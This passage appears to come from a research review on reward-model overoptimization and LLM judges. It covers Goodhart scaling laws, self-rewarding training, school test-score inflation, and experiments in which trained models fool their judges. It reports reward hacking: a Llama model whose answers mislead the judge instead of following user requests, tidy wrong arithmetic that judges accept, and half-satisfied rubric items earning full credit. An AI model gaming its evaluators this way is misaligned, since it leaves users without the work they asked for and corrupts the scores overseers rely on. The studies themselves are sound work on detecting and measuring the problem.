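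Gao and colleagues measured the whole course of overoptimization, which is training on an imperfect score past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving. They used reward models, which learn to score answers from comparisons between them. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for its answers.

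They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the starting model's. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes an answer than the old one did, and averages this over the new model's answers. For best-of-n selection it is at most

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

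which gives 1.84 for n = 16. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α is the rate at which quality would rise if the proxy stayed as accurate as it was initially, and β is how quickly the proxy becomes less useful. Each method has its own values of α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

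Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different faults in the proxy. Noise like that in the selection example lowers α. They attribute β mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as posts far longer than the ones it was trained on when it learned that longer is better. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot by itself make quality fall as the score rises, so the decline they observed must have involved noise with a different distribution or some other fault in the proxy.

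The researchers chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Starting with a larger model didn't change the distance at which the gold score peaked. In reinforcement learning, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the horizontal axis approximately represents training time.

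Gao and colleagues also worked out what should happen over several rounds. If a run of total distance d is divided into k equal rounds, and each round uses a new proxy trained on fresh feedback, then

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Five rounds would therefore add about 1.6βd to the final quality. The paper derives this formula from the single-round curve but doesn't test it. The gain also depends on renewing the proxy between rounds. A developer who runs five rounds against one unchanging judge doesn't get it, because the rounds add up to one longer run.

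These results come from small models in 2022, but later work found a curve of the same shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning curve also fit these methods' results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. An LLM judge's scores can thus reveal overoptimization when training hasn't used that judge's verdicts.

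Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a limit that the older curves left unspecified. They prove that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization can't buy more quality, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good. In their experiments a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the best achievable gold score followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. For that proxy a plain logarithm did almost as well, at 0.990, so the data establish slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%.

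In both sets of experiments, "quality" means the verdict of a larger "gold" reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people actually want. The curves therefore describe a developer who trains on a smaller model that imitates the benchmark's judge. If the judge's verdicts differ systematically from what people want, actual quality may peak before the benchmark score does.

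### When further optimization does harm

Whether quality levels off or falls depends heavily on how often the judge makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same model, in which a score is quality plus independent error, as a developer keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction of candidates. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful.

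With normal errors, quality keeps rising, as in the Hawaii example. If quality is bounded and the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which large values are more common, quality rises to a plateau. If the errors follow a power law, in which very large values are more common still, quality rises, falls sharply, and ends at the level of a candidate picked at random. It falls because a bad answer needs a bigger error than a good one to pass the same threshold, and under a power law, the bigger the error required, the further the actual error tends to overshoot. Among the answers that pass, the worse ones therefore get the highest scores.

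El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective a developer can safely be when errors have such tails. If the score's correlation with quality is 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Best-of-16 selection keeps the top 6%, which would require a correlation of about 0.998 by the same rule. No LLM judge is known to correlate that closely with quality on open-ended answers, so it is important to know whether judges' errors have these tails.

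Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used two reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, meaning that extreme values were rare. This is indirect evidence about the reward models' errors, which the study did not measure. The paper's theorems show why the tails of the errors matter. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, a model trained under a KL penalty can reach any level of quality as the penalty is relaxed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward by very rarely giving an absurdly overrated answer. Such a model is no better than the starting model, and it departs from it so little that the penalty stays small.

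Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this catastrophe, and judged scores are usually bounded. A judge that grades from 0 to 9 can't overrate an answer by more than 9 points. The bound protects developers from the most extreme result, but not from a plateau or from errors that depend on quality.

Such dependence is likely, since the detail that pleases a judge may be just what breaks a request for brevity. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the theory to it. For normal variables with covariance C between quality and error, the real share of the gain becomes

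(V_Q + C) / (V_Q + V_E + 2C)

They show that quality still rises without limit if it varies more than the error does. The later round in the Hawaii example doesn't meet that condition, because V_Q is 0.25 and V_E is 1. Suppose quality and error in this round have a correlation of −0.6, so that C = −0.3. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers then raises the score by 1.42 and lowers quality by 0.11. So selecting by score can lower quality even with ordinary errors, once training has made the answers nearly equal in quality and the judge rewards something that works against the instruction.

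*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the same concern to the optimizer's ability. It proves, in its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy does worse than an agent with no information about the goal, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. It also proves that for any amount of information, some proxy helps if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A judge's score that is safe for a weak model to optimize may therefore be unsafe for a more capable one.

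### Conditions under which self-reward improves a model

Some developers repeatedly have the model judge its own answers and train it on the verdicts. There are proofs that this can work, although it looks like the worst case for a judged score. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability the model assigns to it. The central quantity is the condition number κ, the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer. A model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 50% on every prompt has κ = 2, and one that gives it 1% has κ = 100.

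A single round can fail badly when κ is large. Over T rounds with n training examples each, the chance that the model still isn't confident in its own favourite answer is at most of the order of

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the starting model's condition number, and c is the lowest probability that any round's model assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely, and a model counts as confident when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − δ. The theorem also requires that the set of models considered include the ideal one for the training objective. If n is 10,000 and c is 0.01, each extra round divides the part that depends on the starting model by about 3.3, so a poor starting model soon has little effect.

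However, the convergence is in the model's confidence in its own most likely answers. A model whose most likely Hawaii post breaks the letter-A rule would meet every condition and become more certain of that post. Fu and colleagues likewise describe the early rounds as alignment with the model's own preferences, not with an external one. The bound can also be too loose to guarantee anything for long answers. If the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.9, a 300-token post has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and with n at 10,000 the bound is far above 1.

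A proof that training improves real quality has to assume some connection between the reward and the truth. *G-Zero* (2026) trains a model on pairs of its own answers, one written with a hint and one without. It proves that performance improves if the answer written with the hint really is better in most of the pairs it keeps, and if the pairs cover enough new cases. The theorem guarantees only that at least one round of training produces a good model. That round may not be the last, and identifying it requires a measure that the training didn't use.

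The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar division. One analysis it covers proves that a model training on its own reasoning can converge to the best policy despite occasional wrong steps, if the pre-trained model is good enough. Another found that when the reward came from a majority vote among the model's own answers, performance and reward quality both improved at first, but prolonged training led to sudden collapse.

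*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that when the same weights are trained for both writing and judging, the reward can also rise because the judging becomes more lenient. The training objective does not distinguish this from better writing. Without a correction, the judge came to approve nearly everything, and the model's score on IFEval, which is checked by a program, fell by about 19 points. In the terms used for patients' ratings, the treatment (here, training) changed how the rater uses the scale.

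### Incentives to prepare for the test

Developers can also optimize for a published test when they decide what to work on. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. It proves that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee effort on socially important tasks that the set leaves out. Drawing tasks at random from a private pool does better, because the developer has to prepare for anything that might appear. This advantage fades over repeated rounds as the developer learns what the evaluator tends to ask. To restore it, the evaluator has to extend the pool to cover what it previously missed, since drawing new tasks from the same distribution isn't enough.

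Imitation adds to the pressure. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulates agents who compete on a proxy for a goal, with copies of the winners replacing the losers. The simulated systems settled at a level of corruption that depended on how much information the proxy carried about the goal and how much the agents cared about the goal for its own sake. Training recipes spread from one leaderboard entry to the next in a similar way, although nobody has fitted the simulation to benchmark data.

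### Score gains in American schools

American schools faced these incentives in the 1980s, when states and districts began to hold them accountable for test results. Scores went up, and researchers asked whether pupils had learned more. To find out, they needed an audit test, which is a test of the same subject that nobody has a reason to teach to.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that had used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C, until 1986. The district then switched to a similar product, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The results are in grade equivalents, on which 3.7 was the national median for that time of year, and each figure is for the median school.

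| Year and test | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, Test C, in official use | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| 1987, Test B, first year of use | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1990, Test B, fourth year of use | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 1990, Test C, given again by the researchers | 3.83 | 3.4 |

Official mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived and then recovered completely. On the old test, however, pupils were four months behind pupils in 1986. After the researchers adjusted Test C to norms of about the same date as Test B's, the median school scored 3.7 on it, six months below its official result. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B.

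The reading results were less clear. Scores on the old test had also fallen by about four months, but Test B scores had never recovered, and in 1990 the two tests gave nearly the same median once the norms matched. Inflation was therefore not automatic, but it was large in the subject where official scores had climbed.

Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave about 135 pupils in each subject a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official test. The scores differed from the official ones by no more than a month, so lack of effort can't explain much of the gap. The result also matters for benchmarks, because new questions in the same style reproduced the inflated scores. This suggests that pupils had prepared for that type of test rather than just memorizing particular items, which only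 a different test revealed.

The study covers one grade in one district, and the researchers had promised to keep the district and the tests anonymous. The article *Source of Lake Wobegon* criticizes the idea that high stakes inflate scores, calling the evidence for it thin and objecting to the study's anonymity. Much larger public data from Texas later made a similar comparison possible.

In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared the state's own test, the TAAS, with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils. Texas pupils had to pass the TAAS to graduate, and its results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes how they were paid. The state wrote new questions every year, but their format and content stayed very similar. NAEP had no consequences for anyone, and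 it could cover more of the subject because each pupil answered only a sample of its questions. The researchers expressed all gains in standard deviations to make them comparable across the two tests.

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores on the TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, similar to the gains nationwide. Black and Hispanic pupils also gained more than white pupils on the TAAS, but the NAEP results did not confirm this difference.

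Some of the improvement was real. In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than in the rest of the country, although the TAAS gains were even larger. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* reported an apparent contradiction at the time, because another team at RAND, the research institute that published the Texas study, had recently praised the state's NAEP gains. Both teams could have been right, since Texas could have taught mathematics better and also have had an inflated state test. Nobody could have told from TAAS scores alone how much of the rise was improvement.

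Klein and colleagues quote a warning from Robert Linn, a co-author of the 1991 study, that a gap between two tests doesn't prove the audit test right. The state test might have covered things that Texas taught well and NAEP didn't adequately test. Teachers' accounts from elsewhere make preparation the more likely explanation for at least some gains. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that teachers attributed their schools' initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

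Koretz and McCaffrey (2005) later studied individual test items in *Using IRT DIF methods to evaluate the validity of score gains*. They explored whether differential item functioning (DIF) could show which gains to trust. They compared eighth-grade mathematics items on NAEP between 1990 and 2000 in five states with high gains and five with low gains, using the other participating states as the reference group. They also separated changes in DIF that were a reaction to the testing programme from those that were not, which a benchmark developer would also need to do.

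### Where models differ from pupils

New pupils enter third grade every year, and those who took Test C in 1990 had never prepared for it. A round-5 model inherits round 4's weights and any habits that earlier rounds rewarded, so a nuisance trait can build up in a way that it can't across classes of children. But a developer can keep every checkpoint and give today's audit test to the round-1 model, while Koretz and colleagues had to compare different children four years apart and adjust for changes in national norms.

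Schools also have less flexibility with time than developers do. Klein and colleagues point out that the school day has a fixed length, so hours spent on test preparation are taken from other subjects. A developer can add training on one benchmark's style without removing anything else, so a model may improve in general and become specialized for the test in the same round. Stable results on other tests are therefore no evidence that a judged score is free of inflation.

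The biggest difference between multiple-choice tests and LLM-judged benchmarks is the scoring. A pupil who chooses the right option on a multiple-choice test has answered that question correctly, however she prepared. Her score misleads only because a few dozen questions stand for a whole subject. An LLM judge can also score an individual answer wrongly. If a developer wrote 500 new prompts and had the same judge score the model's answers, the results would reveal tuning to the old prompts but not tuning to the judge's preferences. An audit of a judged benchmark therefore needs a different scorer as well as different questions.

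## Training experiments that check the judge against an independent measure

Some researchers reward a model with one judge's scores during training and periodically evaluate it with a second measure that plays no part in the reward. The second measure may come from human raters, a stronger language model, an answer key or a program, and the conclusions depend heavily on which one the researchers choose.

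### The first self-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on its own judgments. In each round, the current model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them from 0 to 5, and the highest- and lowest-graded answers became a pair for preference training. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% before the first round to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two.

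Members of the team also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The later versions beat a baseline trained only on human-written examples by wider margins, which agrees with GPT-4's verdicts, but the sample was small and the raters had designed the method. The answers also more than doubled in length, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own judging.

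A third round of training can undo the gains of the first two. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested DICE, a method that takes its reward from the model's own probabilities. An answer scored well if the current model made it much more probable than its predecessor had, with a deduction for length. Two rounds of DICE raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 18.2% to 27.6%, but a third round cut it to 20.6%. Zephyr 7B's win rate fell from 20.7% to 14.0% in the third round. When the Llama model graded its own answers in words instead, its win rate also dropped in the third round, from 21.8% to 16.9%.

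The researchers suspected that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the fall. The benchmark score could reflect the damage because the benchmark's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had not provided any of the training rewards. If a developer had trained on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, the score might have kept rising.

### Small judges trained on a larger judge's grades

Liu and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues' overoptimization study with LLM judges and a broad mix of instructions. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained the small judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of the gold judge's grades. Some small judges gave a grade immediately, while the others, called reasoning judges, first wrote out a chain of thought, which they had learned to do from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

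The small judges then provided the rewards for training three other models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 117,000 instructions that the judges hadn't trained on. At each checkpoint, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b graded the model's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Models trained against the non-reasoning judges showed the usual pattern of overoptimization. Most eventually earned the top grade of 9 from their training judge, while the gold judge's grades rose at first and then collapsed. A larger training judge delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but neither that nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold grades kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

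The judges' accuracy on existing answers would not have predicted this split. Liu and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Gold grade during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | rises, then collapses |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | rises, then collapses |
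| 4B, reasoning, not taught gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.1 | stays low or falls |
| 4B, reasoning, taught gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | keeps rising |

The only judge in the table that led to lasting gains agreed with the gold judge less than either of the 14B judges did. Developers usually validate a judge by its agreement with trusted ratings of ordinary answers. That agreement may not carry over to the unfamiliar answers that training produces.

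Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from the Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that its gold grades rose because its answers misled the judge instead of doing what users had asked. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but that judge, gpt-oss-120b, still gave the answers high grades.

The same model then did well on a benchmark not used in its training. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, with GPT-4.1 as judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline, it scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1. On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored 39.1%, about the same as the much larger Qwen3-32B. A second Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, within two points of o3 on both.

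This is a clear failure of invariance, because two systems have nearly the same score on the same prompts even though one of them largely ignores its users' requests. The result also shows that changing the scorer may not reveal the problem. Arena-Hard differed from the first Llama model's training in its judge, its prompts and its use of pairwise comparison, but its judge, GPT-4.1, shared the weakness that the model had learned to exploit in a small Qwen judge.

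This case is extreme, since the other two starting models didn't reach comparable Arena-Hard scores and anyone who read a few of the Llama model's answers would have noticed the problem. A model that wrote passable answers and added a little flattery of the judge would be harder to detect, and the experiment gives no estimate of how often training produces such a model.

### Arithmetic with a hidden answer key

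Arithmetic doesn't require a gold judge, because a program can compare the final number with the correct one. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used GSM8K to measure how far a judge's verdicts can drift from the truth. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four solutions to each training problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then favoured a solution it had accepted over one it had rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only to check the results.

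Zhou made the model answer in a short fixed format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. On the 1,319 test problems, the judge accepted 71.6% of the answers before self-play and 93.8% after it, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, the judge's acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy changed little.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a simple formula. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts most of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones, so

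acceptance = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = acceptance − a = (1 − a)f − am

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy a is (1 − a)f − am, where f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m is the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap is therefore at most 1 − a. Before self-play, accuracy was 0.209, and the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones. These figures give an acceptance rate of 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which matches the observed rate, and a gap of 0.507. After self-play, the gap averaged 0.735 over three runs, against a maximum of about 0.80.

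The bound holds for every judge and every task because a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. It is useful because it shows how far a model's error rate allows the judge's score to exceed the model's accuracy. When Zhou let a model reason at length before answering, its accuracy started at 83.6% and the gap after training was only 0.086. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were few of them. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where accuracy was 89%, the judge slightly underrated the model. A judged benchmark is therefore most vulnerable to inflated scores on the prompts that models still fail, which are also the ones developers most want to improve on.

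In a control run, Zhou kept the training method and data the same but took the reward from the answer key instead of the judge. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. With the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 14 points in the matching comparison while accuracy stayed flat. The drift therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from preference training itself.

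The model might have learned only the preferences of one judge, which scores from a different judge would reveal. To check this, Zhou had the same answers scored by other models that took no part in the training. The figures come from the run with the smallest effect on the unanimous panel.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
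| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge became easier to fool, although the effect was much smaller for Llama than for the Qwen models. The new errors were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and tidy solutions look right to most judges. These errors were not longer or oddly formatted. Using the unanimous panel as the reward made matters worse. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a 14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

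Selection alone produced a similar pattern in programming. A small model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 problems, then judged them itself to choose the best. The gap between the judge's acceptance of solutions and their pass rate on hidden tests grew from 0.20 for a single solution to 0.59 for the best of 16, while the pass rate of the chosen solutions rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Making the judge answer first

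Zhou found that a judge accepted far fewer wrong answers in arithmetic when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. With this requirement, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the model's answer the whole time. With instructions to recompute the solution but no requirement to write down its own answer first, it accepted 71.9%.

A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that exactly match its own will accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. A judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers can't have been solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions.

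When Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer and used the result as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy at arithmetic stayed about the same. The method also requires a judge that can do the task. On the programming problems, having the judge answer first reduced the best-of-16 gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

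The method needs an answer that the judge can match exactly. Two good blog posts about Hawaii may not share a sentence, so a judge that has written its own post still has to decide whether the other one is good. Arena-Hard's original instructions also tell the judge to write its own answer first, but the judge then weighs the answers as a whole, and the arithmetic results don't show that this looser comparison gives the same protection.

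Self-play does not always inflate the judge's score. In a replication with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, while the other two showed no inflation. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a single run without inflation is weak evidence that a training recipe avoids it.

### Twelve pairings of model and judge

Zhou's model judged itself, but developers often use a separate judge that doesn't change during training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested that arrangement with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters for at least 150 steps against judges from four model families. Each judge received the problem and the solution and gave a one-word verdict. The reward was the judge's confidence in "Yes".

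The last column of the table shows how much each judge's false acceptance rate rose during training, as a share of the most it could have risen. The Qwen2.5-7B judge, for instance, accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training, a rise of 31 points out of a possible 84, or 37%.

| Judge | Model | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Acceptance, start → step 150 | Depth |
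|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.85 |
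| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.47 | not recorded | 0.98 |

Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings for which Wang recorded it, but accuracy averaged over repeated runs did not rise by more than 4 points at any check. The wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary solutions. In one accepted by the Qwen2.5-7B judge, every step is correct except the last, which gives the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

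Flat accuracy could also mean that the training was too short for the models to improve. Wang therefore repeated the recipe with the answer key as the reward and tested the results on 500 problems. The 1.5B model gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judge's reward was the reason that model had not improved. The 0.5B model gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so the result doesn't show that the judges kept it from improving. Its collapse to 9% and 2% can be attributed to the weakest judges, because training with the answer key caused no similar drop.

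These collapses also show that it is unsafe to calculate Zhou's bound from the accuracy before training. Zhou often does this, on the grounds that self-play leaves accuracy unchanged. For the 0.5B model, that would put the largest possible gap at 0.67, but under the OLMo-2-1B judge the gap reached 0.98 because accuracy fell almost to zero. A developer who wants the current bound has to measure the current accuracy.

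Within each family the larger judge was fooled less deeply, though for OLMo-2 the difference was barely distinguishable from zero. Size was a poor guide across families, as the depth for judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo-2. A judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers before training was a better guide. Judges that did this well tended to be fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the twelve pairings and a wide interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Even the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end.

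Wang designed some of the pairings to test the rival explanation that the judge's advantage over the model matters more than the judge's own ability. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5B model than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B model, yet training fooled the 3B judge about three and a half times sooner. This counts against the rival explanation, but twelve pairings were too few to distinguish the two explanations statistically.

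The results also depended on how accuracy was measured. During the first 50 steps of training against the 3B judge, the accuracy of the 0.5B model's randomly sampled answers rose by 13 points, but the accuracy of its most probable answers changed by less than half a point. Training had mostly made the model give its most probable answers more often, much as in Fu and colleagues' theory of self-reward, so the rise is not evidence of much new ability. It is not a sign that the model was exploiting the judge either, because the same thing happened early in training with the answer key.

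Both arithmetic studies used small models and weak judges, and Wang's judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. A judge that reasons step by step would catch a sum like 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 far more often. The studies show that a judge's score can rise a lot without any gain in correctness, and that the judge's reward can be the cause. They don't show how large the effect would be with a large model, a reasoning judge and a request for a blog post. Most blog posts are neither simply right nor wrong, so there is no single accuracy from which to calculate a ceiling.

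### Stronger judges and rewards with fixed criteria

A study with larger judges and longer answers found both real improvement and exploitation of the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain, and a judge decided which items the answer satisfied. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and gpt-oss-120b in the other. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

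With GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of rubric items newly credited by the judge that all three panel members rejected. This share grew during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, and the panel's score rose with the reward.

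Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark outside the experiment, followed the same pattern. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316 and was still improving at the end. A developer who stopped the weaker-judge run at step 200 would have kept a real improvement, but nothing in the training reward indicated that they should stop there.

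In about a third of 53,447 items that the judges wrongly credited, the rubric asked for two things and the answer did only one. A model trained with these judges could learn to satisfy half of a compound instruction and still get the full reward. In other cases, the judge credited a claim that it had inferred but the answer never made, or a passage that was on the right topic but missed the specific point. The proportions of these errors were almost the same for both judges, but the weaker judge made about seven times as many errors overall.

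Even grading with the stronger judge didn't establish whether the answers were better. Judges that compared answers without seeing the rubrics preferred those from the model before training. The trained model covered more of the points listed in the rubrics, but its answers had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Whether it improved therefore depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure rubric coverage or overall answer quality.

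The panel consists of language models, so its reliability matters. Its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on agreement with human graders, which is in the range human graders reach with one another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training judge with a stronger judge from another family, defends the comparison by arguing that a constant bias in either judge can't make one curve rise while the other falls. For example, if the stronger judge is always half a point too harsh, its whole curve shifts down by half a point without changing shape.

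This argument covers only constant biases. If two judges' scores diverge during training, that is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but if their scores rise together, the judges may both be right or may both miss the same flaw, as GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b did with the Llama model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets around this problem by planting the flaw deliberately, so the researchers know which bias a model might exploit.

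Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in front of it, and the researchers measure how much less probable the same answers are without the rubric. If training has taught the model the rubric's criteria, the difference shrinks. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. However, any fault in the rubrics also affects this measure.

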